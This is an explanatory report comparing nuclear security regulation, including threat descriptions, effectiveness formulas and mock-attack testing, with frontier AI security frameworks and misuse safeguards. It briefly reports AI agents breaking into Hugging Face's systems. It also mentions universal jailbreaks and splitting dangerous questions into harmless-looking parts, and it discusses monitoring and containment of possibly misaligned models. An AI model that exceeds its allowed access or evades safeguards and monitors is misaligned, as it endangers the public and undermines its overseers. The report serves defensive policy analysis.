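The IAEA's guide on threat descriptions adds three situations in which a state should consider a design basis threat even though the possible consequences are lower: a known adversary intends to attack, a highly capable adversary has unknown intentions, or the intelligence is too thin or unreliable to support a simpler description. The second situation also describes an advanced AI model that its developer cannot yet confirm to be aligned. By this reasoning, before such a model reaches the highest tier, its developer should describe in detail what it could do as an adversary.

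States can combine the two approaches in several ways. A state can require results for the most dangerous material and prescribe measures for the rest. It can also prescribe measures on certain subjects at every site, such as checking employees' trustworthiness or protecting sensitive information, and require results for everything else. Or it can divide the work by threat, requiring results against armed attack and prescribing measures against insiders. Dividing by threat is practical because a site can stage a mock armed attack, but it is much harder to test realistically whether a long-serving employee would betray the site.

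### Assurance, cost and the risk of complying without protection

The main argument for requiring results is that a site can have every prescribed measure and still lose its material. Suppose the regulations call for a fence of a certain height, a camera at each corner and guards on duty, and an inspector finds all of them in good order. If the barriers delay thieves for only four minutes after the cameras confirm an intrusion, and the guards take six to arrive, the thieves still get away. The 2018 guide acknowledges that prescriptive requirements are better suited to checking measures one at a time than to demonstrating that the whole system works.

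When the rule requires a result, an operator can also comply without protecting the material. The operator helps write the attack scenarios and has a financial reason to prefer ones that its guards can win. The IAEA therefore wants the regulator to verify the data and methods in the operator's evaluation, and suggests that an independent party could carry out some tests, such as timing how long a sample barrier withstands the adversary's tools. Even so, an omitted scenario is harder for an inspector to notice than the absence of a prescribed measure such as a fence.

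Performance-based requirements also need more expertise. The regulator needs people who can judge a design, and the operator needs people who can produce one and keep the threat description secret. A state with one research reactor may have neither. The IAEA accepts that a lack of resources may influence the choice, but says a state that needs the greater assurance of a design basis threat should provide the staff and money for it. For a laboratory with Category III material in a low-threat region, a detailed analysis could cost more than good locks and alarms. The IAEA considers prescribed measures particularly suitable in such cases.

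At a larger site, required results can cost less to meet than prescribed measures, because the operator can spend money where its own protection is weakest, whereas a general rule has to cover sites with very different layouts. Prescribed measures also give many sites the same weakness. If somebody invents a tool that quickly opens the prescribed lock, thieves can use it at every site until the regulator changes the rule. A regulator that requires results can issue a new threat description and leave each site to respond, although the sites may still need months to rebuild.

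Prescribed measures are easier to inspect than required results. Two inspectors will agree on whether a log exists or a door is locked, and an operator can prepare for the inspection without hiring an analyst. For AI, this also helps the public, which has no inspectors of its own. A journalist or former employee can say whether a company encrypts its weights, but may be unable to say whether it has reduced the risk of theft enough.

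Some differences between AI and nuclear security favor prescribed measures, and others favor required results. AI safeguards are newer, so a regulator that fixes a list of measures today may choose ones that turn out not to work. Results are also easier to check than at a site with armed guards, because a team can attack a software safeguard thousands of times without endangering anyone. The shortage of expertise is harder to solve, because the people best able to judge a frontier developer's security often work for frontier developers.

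### Rules and principles in AI regulation

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examines a related choice in regulating frontier AI, between high-level principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, and specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they can become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that does not yet know which behaviour would best serve its aim.

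They recommended that governments start with principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and urgently build up regulators' own expertise. Regulation should then probably become more rule-based over time. They based this advice on the assumptions that people understood the risks poorly, that the risks were changing fast, that many safety practices were new, and that developers were in the best position to improve those practices. The case for a rule is stronger where a practice has since matured, as encryption and two-person approval have in ordinary computer security.

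Principles and nuclear performance-based requirements both leave the means to the company, but a nuclear operator also receives a description of the adversary and a level of effectiveness to reach. A principle such as "weights should be secure" specifies neither, so two companies could follow it in good faith while one prepares for amateurs and the other for a foreign intelligence service. A government that adopts principles for AI therefore gets the flexibility of the performance-based approach without much of its assurance, unless it also specifies the adversary and the standard of proof.

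Nuclear guidance has developed in a different direction from the one Schuett and colleagues expected for AI. It began largely with recommended measures and has put more weight on results as evaluation methods improved. But both directions can lead to a similar mix, in which regulators prescribe the measures that nearly every site needs and require results where the right design depends on the site or where the possible harm justifies the extra analysis.

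### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights contains both required results and measures, which are easy to confuse. It defines each of its five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer can probably stop, so each level is a performance-based requirement.

The report also gives a benchmark for each level, a list of measures that should roughly achieve it. RAND called these benchmarks preliminary. It drew on 38 ways of attacking a developer, from bribing employees to exploiting unknown software flaws, and estimated which attackers could use each one. Its more urgent recommendations included keeping all copies of the weights on a few controlled systems and giving fewer people access to them.

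A company that says it meets "level 3" could mean that it has installed the measures in the benchmark or that it could stop a criminal syndicate. An auditor can confirm that the measures are installed from documents and site visits, but confirming that they would stop the syndicate takes a realistic attack or a careful analysis. The result can also change as attackers improve, even if the company changes nothing. A framework that cites the RAND levels should therefore specify which meaning applies.

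IAEA categories classify nuclear material by how dangerous it is. The RAND levels describe only how strong the protection is, so a framework that uses them still has to decide which capability calls for which level.

### How AI documents word their safeguards

| Document | Result required | Measures named | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | Examples of safeguards and security controls | Principle |
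| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | Security roughly in line with a RAND level for each critical capability | Few | Performance-based in form |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Protection of weights against listed attackers | Broad areas, including access control, monitoring and audits | Combined |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | A published argument about the remaining risk | Goals in a public roadmap | Principle with targets the company sets for itself |
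| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Protection against attackers that the developer names | A list of security measures, with equivalent substitutes allowed | Combined |

Google DeepMind links capabilities to protection most directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security in line with RAND's level 2 for a model that could substantially help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. Because RAND defines its levels by type of attacker, a reader can tell whom the security should stop. Level 2 may look low for weapons of mass destruction, because it isn't meant to stop well-organised criminal groups, but outsiders can at least see the choice and dispute it.

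OpenAI's wording gives outsiders less to dispute because it requires only that safeguards for High and Critical models leave the risks "sufficiently minimized". A group of company leaders recommends which safeguards are sufficient. The framework's appendices give examples, but a developer could apply many of them weakly or strongly. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observed in 2025 that the company had specified security controls and misuse safeguards for High biological capabilities but had not worked out its response to Critical ones. A broad standard is understandable for a level that no model had reached, but it became a practical problem with Astra in August 2026.

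Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy resembled the IAEA's combined approach. It listed the attackers its security had to stop, and required the company to model threats, follow established security frameworks and commission audits. When Anthropic first applied this standard to a released model, in May 2025, it reported more than 100 security controls, including early limits on outgoing data. Anthropic chose the controls itself, but readers could judge them against the attackers listed in the policy.

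Version 3 relies more on explanation. Anthropic sets out security and safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and publishes Risk Reports, in which it assesses how its models' capabilities, the threats and the safeguards fit together. Like a nuclear security plan, a Risk Report can be more informative than a list of measures because it explains how the parts of a system work together. But a nuclear operator's plan has to meet an objective set by the state, while Anthropic treats its roadmap as a set of public goals rather than firm commitments. Readers can check whether the company met its goals, but they must judge for themselves whether the goals were high enough.

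The security part of the EU Code comes closest to the combined approach used in nuclear regulation. A developer names the attackers it intends to stop, then implements the measures listed in an appendix. These include keeping a register of where unreleased weights are stored, encrypting the weights, and vetting staff who could gain access to them. If a listed measure does not suit the developer, it can substitute another that achieves the same objective. Allowing substitutes addresses the main complaint about prescribed measures, that they prevent better solutions, while the list gives officials specific measures to ask about.

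The Code also exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can already download. This is similar to the IAEA's treatment of material below Category III, except that the IAEA's threshold quantities stay fixed, while the Code's exempt group grows whenever a developer releases a more capable open model.

Some laws require disclosure rather than a particular measure or result. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they approach certain subjects, including the security of unreleased weights, but does not set a required level of security. A disclosure rule lets outsiders compare companies and could be a useful early step for a regulator that does not yet know what to require.

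### OpenAI's move towards fixed rules in 2026

After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI added more definite measures. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, linked the changes to that incident and to the early evidence about Astra. While rewriting its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also required monitoring for its most capable training runs, which took about 20 percent extra computation, according to Constantin.

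That figure illustrates an advantage of prescribing a measure. Once a company fixes the measure, it can calculate the cost in advance and budget for it in every run. A competitor or regulator can also judge whether other companies could afford the same requirement. But the cost does not measure how many harmful actions the monitoring would catch.

On 29 September, OpenAI proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a mixture of prescribed measures and required results. Developers should store records of agents' actions where nobody can later alter them, a measure an auditor could verify in an afternoon. They should also run live monitoring with "high recall", meaning that it catches most harmful actions. This is a required result,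 but it has no figure attached. A company might describe recall as high whether a monitor catches 80 percent of harmful actions, missing 200 in every 1,000, or 99 percent, missing ten.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A developer that cannot yet make such a case has a good reason to adopt fixed measures in the meantime. Similarly, a nuclear regulator may prescribe measures because a detailed threat assessment is not feasible.

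By November, OpenAI had moved closer to combining prescribed measures with required results. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it trains frontier models without live internet access, which is a prescriptive rule. It also evaluates at each stage whether all the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During training, when OpenAI knows least about whether a model will behave as intended, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. After release, it relies more on the model's alignment and the controls around it.

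A fixed rule against internet access is sensible because the developer does not have to estimate how likely a particular model is to misuse a connection, and the Hugging Face incident showed how damaging a wrong estimate can be. The judgment about whether combined protections are sufficient is harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI has its strongest models attack the containment, so the adversary is at least realistic, but the company still decides how often the containment has to hold to be sufficient.

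Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, described a graded approach when she said that the new requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported. eWeek added that the bigger test would be whether the next Preparedness Framework makes the emergency measures permanent. Writing them into the framework would make clear which measures apply at which level, so a later team could not drop one unnoticed.

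### One requirement written in three ways

Suppose a regulator wants a developer to protect a model from a criminal group at RAND's level 3. The weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. The figures in the requirements below are illustrative.

A prescriptive version could consist of four rules:

- Keep the weights only on servers listed in a register, and encrypt them in storage.
- Limit outgoing data from those servers to 10 gigabytes a day.
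- Have two employees approve every transfer of the weights.
- Store access logs where nobody can alter them, and review them every 30 days.

An inspector could check these rules quickly, but how well they protect the weights depends on how much a thief can compress the model. At 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to take the uncompressed weights, and the developer would review the logs at least three times in that period. If a thief could shrink the model to a sixteenth of its size, as Brown and colleagues did with a small one, the copy would take up 62.5 gigabytes and leave in just over six days. A theft that began at a random time would then have about a 79 percent chance of finishing before the next review, even if the developer complied with all four rules. The regulator would have to follow research on compression and amend the rules whenever new results weakened them.

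A performance-based version could read: "The developer must show at least a 90 percent chance of preventing this group from removing a usable copy of the weights." The regulator would also specify whether the group has help from an insider and what tools it can buy. Because the rule covers any "usable copy," the developer would have to account for compression. When the new research appeared, the developer could lower the limit to half a gigabyte a day, which would stretch the theft to 125 days. If customers needed more data than that, the developer could keep the old limit and check for intruders daily instead of monthly.

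The 90 percent requirement is hard to apply. Two competent analysts could study the same defences and arrive at very different probabilities, because nobody has long records of criminal groups trying to steal frontier models. The developer would also prefer the analyst with the higher figure. Without an agreed method, the requirement could become as vague as "sufficiently minimized" and more expensive to apply.

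A combined version would keep the register, encryption, two-employee approval and unalterable logs as fixed rules, because they help against almost any thief and their value depends little on how far a model can be compressed. The right limit on outgoing data and the right time between reviews do depend on compression, so the developer would set both and show that they achieve the required result. The regulator could have ordinary inspectors check the fixed rules and reserve its few specialists for reviewing the developer's analysis.

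The requirement could also vary with the model's tier. Fixed rules alone would be enough for a model with modest abilities, as they are for Category III material at a site that faces little threat. Once a model crossed a capability threshold, the developer would also have to show that its safeguards achieve the required result. But if each company chose its own assumed attacker and required percentage, two companies could meet the same requirement with very different levels of protection. To prevent that, a government would have to set both, as states already do for operators of the most dangerous nuclear sites.

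## Calculating whether a protection system is effective

A requirement such as a 90 percent chance of stopping an attacker is hard to enforce unless analysts agree on how to calculate that chance. The standard method for nuclear sites is to compare the time an attacker still needs to finish with the time the guards need to arrive, then estimate how likely the guards are to get there first and win. The method also works for AI safeguards, but the inputs are much less certain.

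### The effectiveness formula

The IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, published in July 2025 as No. 49-T in the Nuclear Security Series, defines measures for detection, delay and response.

The probability of detection is the probability of sensing multiplied by the probability of correct assessment, because an alarm counts only once somebody has confirmed it. If a fence sensor reacts to 95 percent of intruders and the alarm station correctly assesses 90 percent of those alarms, the site detects about 86 percent of intruders at the fence.

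Delay is simply a time, but response has two measures. The probability of interruption is the chance that the guards reach the adversary before the theft or sabotage is complete. The probability of neutralization is the chance that the guards, once there, stop the adversary or make the adversary give up. System effectiveness, the probability that the system stops a given adversary on a given path, is the product of the two:

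*P*<sub>E</sub> = *P*<sub>I</sub> × *P*<sub>N</sub>

Guards who would win every fight but arrive in time for only half of them give a site an effectiveness of 50 percent.

This equation appears in an annex to the July 2022 draft of the same guide, *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, but the final version omits that annex. The equation is part of a method from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Sandia's training slides, *Foundations of Physical Protection Systems* (2014), teach students to design and judge a whole site by its effectiveness against the design basis threat.

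### When detection comes too late

In this example, thieves have to pass three sensors to reach a store of plutonium. The last two columns show whether detection at each sensor would give the guards enough time.

| Sensor | Probability of detection | Time the thieves still need | Guards take 240 seconds | Guards take 360 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.8 | 420 seconds | In time | In time |
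| Building door | 0.5 | 300 seconds | In time | Too late |
| Vault door | 0.9 | 120 seconds | Too late | Too late |

Detection is timely if the thieves still need more time to finish the theft than the guards need to reach them. The last sensor that meets this condition is the critical detection point. If the thieves pass it unnoticed, the guards cannot interrupt them.

If the guards take 240 seconds to respond, the critical detection point is the building door. The thieves avoid interruption only if the fence and door sensors both miss them, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the probability of interruption is 0.90. If the guards win 80 percent of the resulting fights, system effectiveness is 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the guards take 360 seconds, only the fence sensor can detect the thieves in time, and effectiveness falls to 0.80 × 0.8 = 0.64.

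The site has the same three sensors in both cases, so a list of its equipment would not show the difference. The chance that at least one sensor detects the thieves is 99 percent, but that figure includes alarms that come too late. Even a perfect sensor at the vault door would not improve effectiveness. A stronger vault door that took another 130 seconds to cut through would raise effectiveness to 0.79, because the guards could then respond in time to the vault alarm. Adding the same delay outside the fence would not help, because no sensor would have detected the thieves yet.

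For this reason, Sandia's slides warn that a required list of features can give a false sense of security. A regulator can also set a standard for each component, such as requiring the perimeter to detect 95 percent of people who run, crawl or jump across it. This helps the operator choose good sensors but still does not show whether the guards would arrive in time.

Real response times vary, and the draft's general formula allows for this. For each sensor, the analyst multiplies the probability that it is the first to detect the thieves by the probability that the guards then arrive in time, and adds the results:

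*P*<sub>I</sub> = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *P*(first detection at sensor *j*) × *P*(time remaining at *j* > response time)

The probability of first detection at the building door, for example, is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, because the fence sensor has to miss first. The guards might take 240 seconds on average, but arrive within 420 seconds in only 95 percent of drills, within 300 seconds in 70 percent, and never within 120 seconds. The probability of interruption would then be 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.83, and effectiveness would be 0.66. An analyst who used only the average response time would report 0.72.

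Responders may also arrive in groups. Under the IAEA draft, the analyst calculates effectiveness for each group and reports the highest result. If two guards arrive after 240 seconds and would win half the time, effectiveness is 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45. If a larger force arrives after 360 seconds and would win 90 percent of the time, effectiveness is 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.72. In this example, the site does better to rely on the larger force, even though it arrives later.

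### Finding the weakest path

Thieves can choose their route, so a high probability of interruption on one path is little evidence that the site is well protected. In path analysis, the analyst draws the site as a network of areas and barriers, assigns each a probability of detection and a delay, then searches for the path with the lowest probability of interruption. The IAEA judges the design by that path, and considers the design inadequate if the probability of interruption there is too low.

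Suppose thieves could also enter the example site through the roof, where a single sensor has a 0.6 probability of detecting them while they still have 300 seconds of work left. If the guards take 240 seconds to arrive, the probability of interruption on this path is 0.6 and effectiveness is 0.48. Money spent on the fence and doors would be wasted until the operator had secured the roof.

The thieves also choose how to defeat each barrier, such as by climbing a fence or cutting it, and each method has its own delay and chance of detection. They gain most from being quiet before the critical detection point, because an alarm there would bring the guards in time, and from being fast after it. The analyst can therefore start at the end of the path and work backwards, assuming the fastest method for each task until the remaining tasks would take the thieves longer than the guards need to arrive,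 and the quietest methods for everything before that point.

If every delay and probability is a fixed number, software can sometimes find the weakest path with the kind of shortest-route algorithm that navigation systems use. When times vary, those algorithms may fail, and the analyst then has to check every path on a simplified map or use a search that will probably find the weakest one.

Some attacks do not follow a single path, since attackers may stage a diversion, split into two teams or get help from an employee. Analysts study these attacks as separate scenarios, using tabletop exercises or computer simulations. A lone insider is especially hard to fit to a timeline because they can take small amounts over many months. For this case, the draft suggests estimating the chance of detection at each stage, such as taking the material from its container, leaving the building and passing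 the gate.

### Where the numbers come from

The inputs come from tests, models and expert judgement. Testers measure delay by timing how long sample barriers hold, and response by timing the whole sequence from assessing the alarm to reaching the right position. Operators keep the results in a data library for later calculations. They can also use results from the armed forces, national laboratories or manufacturers, although manufacturers have an interest in good results.

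A measured probability also needs a confidence level, which depends on the number of tests. In an IAEA example, an operator wants to show with 95 percent confidence that a sensor detects at least 85 percent of intruders. If the sensor catches every tester, 19 tests are enough, because a sensor with a true detection rate below 85 percent would pass all 19 less than 5 percent of the time. If it misses one tester, the operator needs 30 tests. Showing a detection rate of at least 95 percent with the same confidence takes 59 tests without a miss.

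An operator can easily test a motion sensor by sending 59 people past it, but it cannot blow up 59 vault walls to test how well they resist explosives. The IAEA acknowledges that budgets allow only a few explosives tests and force-on-force exercises, in which one team attacks the site and another defends it. The evidence for neutralization is therefore often thin, although neutralization affects the final result as much as interruption does. In the first example, if experts agreed only that the guards would win between 60 and 90 percent of fights, effectiveness could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.81. Reporting only 0.72 would conceal most of the experts' uncertainty.

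More elaborate software does not solve this problem. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Assessment Methodologies for Regulated Facilities* (2019) describes how tools developed over about 30 years from simple manual methods into complex simulations that need more data, and more kinds of data. A simulation can produce a precise figure from dozens of guesses, so a simpler calculation with well-tested inputs may be more trustworthy.

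### What the calculation can miss

The 0.90 probability of interruption in the example depends on the fence and door sensors failing independently. In practice, fog could blind the cameras at both places, or one tired operator could dismiss both alarms. If the door sensor missed every intruder that the fence sensor missed, it would add nothing, and the probability would be 0.80.

Attackers can cause such a shared failure on purpose. They might combine a physical attack with a computer attack, for instance by sending false camera images to the alarm station, which the IAEA calls a blended attack. If there were a 10 percent chance that they had disabled both sensors this way, the probability of interruption would fall from 0.90 to 0.81. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal the weakness. The IAEA lists this as a drawback of testing components individually and recommends also testing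 them in combination.

A detection rate can also overstate protection against adaptive adversaries, because it is an average over the methods that testers tried, and a thief can choose the method that works best. A sensor that detects 90 percent of people who walk, run or crawl past it may detect nobody who knows its blind spot. Path analysis partly allows for this because the analyst looks for the attacker's best route, but only among routes and methods that somebody has thought of. The IAEA therefore recommends keeping a library of ways to defeat the system and revising it continually, which reduces the problem but cannot eliminate it.

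The result also depends on the assumed adversary, which comes from the design basis threat. A stronger adversary could have a better chance of success. The calculation assumes that an attack happens, so an effectiveness of 0.72 does not mean that the site has a 28 percent chance of losing its plutonium.

These weaknesses make the method more reliable for comparing two designs than for certifying one. If an analyst overestimates the guards' skill, both designs will look too good, but the better design will probably still score higher. A regulator that requires a minimum effectiveness of, say, 0.80 has to trust the inputs much more.

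### Delayed monitoring and real-time blocking of AI misuse

The comparison between the attacker's remaining time and the defender's response time also applies to a customer who misuses an AI model. The developer detects misuse when it confirms a problem in a conversation flagged by a classifier, a program that looks for dangerous requests or answers. It responds by withholding the answer, closing the account or alerting the police.

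If staff take a day to act on a flagged conversation, they are too late to stop help that the user receives within an hour. A more accurate classifier would not change this, just as a better sensor at the vault door did not help the guards. A filter that checks each answer before the user sees it can stop the help, because the user has to wait for the check.

Slower monitoring is still useful against slower projects. Suppose a user needs 300 answers, requested at ten a day for 30 days, and a daily review has an independent 2 percent chance of catching each request. The review comes too late for the last day's ten requests, but the chance that it catches at least one of the other 290 is 1 − 0.98<sup>290</sup> = 99.7 percent. If a user needs only ten answers and gets them all in an hour, the same review would come too late.

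Closing an account corresponds to interruption, and keeping the user out corresponds to neutralization. If half of banned users return unnoticed under another name, the bans are at most 50 percent effective, even if the developer catches everyone the first time. The police may have more time than the developer does, because someone who already has written instructions for a pathogen may need months to buy equipment and make it. A report to the police that leads to a search within a week could still prevent the attack.

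If a developer publishes only the share of harmful requests its monitor catches, readers can't calculate whether its safeguards are effective. They also need to know how soon the developer acts and how long the harm would take to carry out.

### Repeated attempts

A failed raid on a nuclear site will probably end with the attackers dead or under arrest, so the outcome of a single attack matters most. For AI misuse, small chances add up over many tries, as the example of the four-person group showed. If each try is independent and has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent. To keep that chance below 5 percent, the developer would have to reduce the chance per try to about 1 in 2,000.

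It could also limit the number of tries. If each failure carried a 10 percent chance of a permanent ban, a user with a 1 percent chance of success per try would have at most about a 9 percent chance of succeeding before being banned, however many tries they planned. Bans would help much less if users could evade them.

Tries are rarely independent, and this can make the calculation wrong in either direction. A filter might reliably block 99 topics out of 100 and always miss the other one. A user who asked about a blocked topic 100 times would then fail every time. Another user might learn from each refusal or find a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the model answer any question as if it had no safeguards, and then succeed on nearly every try.

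### A safety case for misuse safeguards

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two ways a developer can argue that the risk of misuse is low enough. The developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, which is an inability safety case, or that safeguards prevent misuse of an ability the model has, which is a control safety case. A control safety case needs something like the nuclear calculation, because the developer has to show that the safeguards are strong enough.

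Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked out such a calculation for an imaginary developer. They consider novices with less than $30,000 who want to cause large-scale harm. The developer aims to show that its AI assistant adds no more than a set amount to the harm expected each year.

The developer first collects harmful requests that represent the steps of the project. A paid red team then tries to get answers past the safeguards. For each team member, the developer records how many requests the model fulfils over time. The developer scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards).

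Constant bans would waste the red team's time, so the developer instead tells members when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their scores. To set the penalty, a second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. The result is an estimate of how much time the safeguards add for a user.

The developer then converts this time into risk with an "uplift model":

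*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The integral averages the chance of success over people with different amounts of patience. The developer calculates *R* for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds.

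In this model, safeguards reduce risk by slowing users down. Someone who makes two requests a day needs 30 days to make 60 requests. If getting past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the user has the same chance of success on day 60 as they would have had on day 30 with an unprotected assistant. Some users will have given up by then.

The invented figures below show how the calculation works. Of the people who make an attempt, 70 percent will spend one month on it and 30 percent will spend six months. The safeguards double the time each step takes.

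| | Chance of success in one month | Chance of success in six months | Expected successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 3.7 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 22.0 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.4% | 2.5% | 10.3 |

Safeguards reduce the number of successes the assistant adds per 1,000 attempts from 18.3 to 6.6, or by 64 percent. Whether 6.6 is acceptable depends on how many attempts people make, how much damage each success does and how much added harm the developer has decided to allow.

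Clymer and colleagues also simulated what happens if a universal jailbreak appears after release. In their example, the risk takes three months to rise above the limit, because novices need time to complete their projects. The developer has promised to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month. This passes the nuclear test of timely detection, because the response takes less time than the risk takes to reach the limit. Both figures are illustrative, and the paper does not report how much any real developer's safeguards reduce misuse.

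Clymer and colleagues write that the calculation depends on six assumptions, "some of which are false", but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. One is that attempts are independent, which would be wrong if users shared a jailbreak. Another is that users make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. This ignores much of what an adaptive adversary would do, which might include breaking a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts.

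The model also uses the same number of attempts with and without the assistant, but an assistant that made a biological attack seem feasible could tempt more people to try. Similarly, the simulation assumes that news of a jailbreak does not lead to more attempts. If it did, the risk could pass the limit in less than three months, leaving the developer less time to respond.

The inputs vary in quality, as they do for a nuclear site. A developer can measure how long a red team needs to get past its safeguards, and repeat the test when the safeguards change. It has to rely on experts to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how patient they would be and how much damage they would do. Clymer and colleagues describe their own calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think an uncertain model is generally better than none. They suggest cautious assumptions as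 one remedy, but warn that too much caution could produce false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily.

The method works best for harm that takes a novice weeks or months and many requests to cause. Clymer and colleagues leave harms that happen much faster as an open problem. If a few answers were enough to cause serious damage within days, a developer that needed a month to respond would be too late and would have to rely on safeguards that block those answers.

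## Testing protection against a simulated adversary

How often the guards would win a fight is the hardest input to measure when analysts calculate a site's effectiveness. Operators come closest to measuring it in force-on-force exercises, which also reveal weaknesses that an inspector would not find in a security plan. But a site holds so few of these exercises that even a long run of wins is weak evidence that the guards would stop a real attack.

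### From the checklist to the mock attack

A July 2022 draft of the IAEA's evaluation guide lists tests ranging from a simple checklist to a mock attack on the whole site. The table shows the main ones.

| Test | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | An inspector confirms that each required measure is present | Whether the operator complies with the rules | Whether the measures would stop an attack |
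| Component test | Testers trigger a sensor or time how long a sample barrier holds | How well one part works | Whether the parts work together |
| Limited-scope test | A guard searches a visitor, or an alarm operator assesses an alarm | Whether one person does one job properly | Whether the whole team would cope with an attack |
| Tabletop exercise | Players move guards and attackers on a map or scale model | Whether the defence plan makes sense | Whether people could carry it out in time |
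| Computer simulation | Software plays out an attack, with or without human players | How results vary over many runs | Whether the assumptions are correct |
| Force-on-force exercise | A mock attacking team takes on the guards at the real site | Whether the whole system works against one attack on one day | How it would do against other attacks |

Simple tests are still useful because an operator can repeat them often and fix the problems they reveal. An inspector can also use a checklist to identify which parts of the site need closer examination. An evaluator can test some measures just by watching, for example by sitting in the alarm station to see whether the staff assess alarms correctly, or by observing whether two people stay together in the vault.

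A force-on-force exercise can reveal problems that arise only when many people act at once, which testing each guard's marksmanship separately would miss. After watching exercises, the NRC advised plants to change how their guards move and identify targets, so that the guards would be less likely to shoot one another.

A simulation can run the same attack thousands of times, which no site could do with real people. An operator can use a few live exercises to check the simulation's assumptions about how fast and how well people act, and then use the simulation to explore attacks the site has no time to stage.

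### How often sites hold exercises

The IAEA's 2011 recommendations call for performance tests, including appropriate exercises, at least once a year at sites with Category I material (paragraph 4.49). The IAEA's 2018 guide allows comprehensive force-on-force exercises, which are full mock attacks, to be held every two to three years (paragraph 3.30). An operator could follow both by holding smaller exercises every year, such as timing the guards' response to an alarm, and a full mock attack every second or third year.

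A 2005 US law requires the NRC to evaluate security at least once every three years at the sites it selects. The evaluations must include force-on-force exercises that simulate the design basis threat as fully as practicable, and the NRC must limit conflicts of interest that could affect the result. Plants also hold their own annual exercises. Nearly all the American results concern sabotage of power plants, because the NRC oversees only two fuel plants with Category I material.

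### How an American exercise works

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the agency ran the exercises in 2025. Inspectors first spent a week at the plant, studying its defences and playing out attacks on a model of the site. They then wrote scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with advice from members of the US Special Operations Command.

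Two weeks later, a mock adversary force carried out the attacks. Both sides used laser equipment and weapons that fired blanks. At a power plant, the attackers tried to reach a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. A second group of guards stayed out of the exercise to protect the plant.

The NRC rated each exercise in one of four ways:

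- **Effective:** the guards carried out the protection plan successfully.
- **Marginal:** the guards saved part of the target set, but the attackers reached the rest before the guards stopped them.
- **Ineffective:** the guards failed to protect the target set.
- **Indeterminate:** something distorted the exercise so much that the inspectors could not judge the result.

An exercise could be indeterminate even if the guards won. They might have stopped the attackers with a tactic that was not in their plan or training, in which case the inspectors would have learned little about whether the plan works.

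### The American record

The NRC began its first programme of these exercises in 1991. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, reports that by 1998 the agency had tested 57 of the 68 operating plants, and that 27 of those tested (47 percent) had failed to stop the mock attackers. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter security.

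An official announcement supports the number of plants tested. The NRC cancelled the programme in the summer of 1998 but reversed the decision after staff objections reached the press. When the NRC (1998) reinstated the tests that November, it said that 11 plants had not had one, which fits Lyman's total. The number of failures is harder to confirm. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Drops Anti-Terrorist Tests at Nuclear Plants* (1998) quotes the programme's head, David Orrik, on one reactor where the mock attackers simulated enough sabotage to cause a core melt, but this does not establish how many plants failed.

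If the 47 percent figure is correct, it may understate how vulnerable the plants were. GAO's *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003) reviewed reports on 80 exercises held up to September 2001. It was easier for the plants to win because they used stronger defences than on a normal day, the attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and the exercises did not test the full design basis threat. Some participants also carried rubber guns, which left unclear who would have hit whom. Each plant had an exercise only once every eight years.

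The NRC answered that the issues GAO raised were relatively minor and that GAO had overlooked changes made since September 2001. The NRC had suspended the exercises after the attacks that month and started a redesigned programme in November 2004. Plants had three NRC-led exercises per inspection until about 2014, and two after that.

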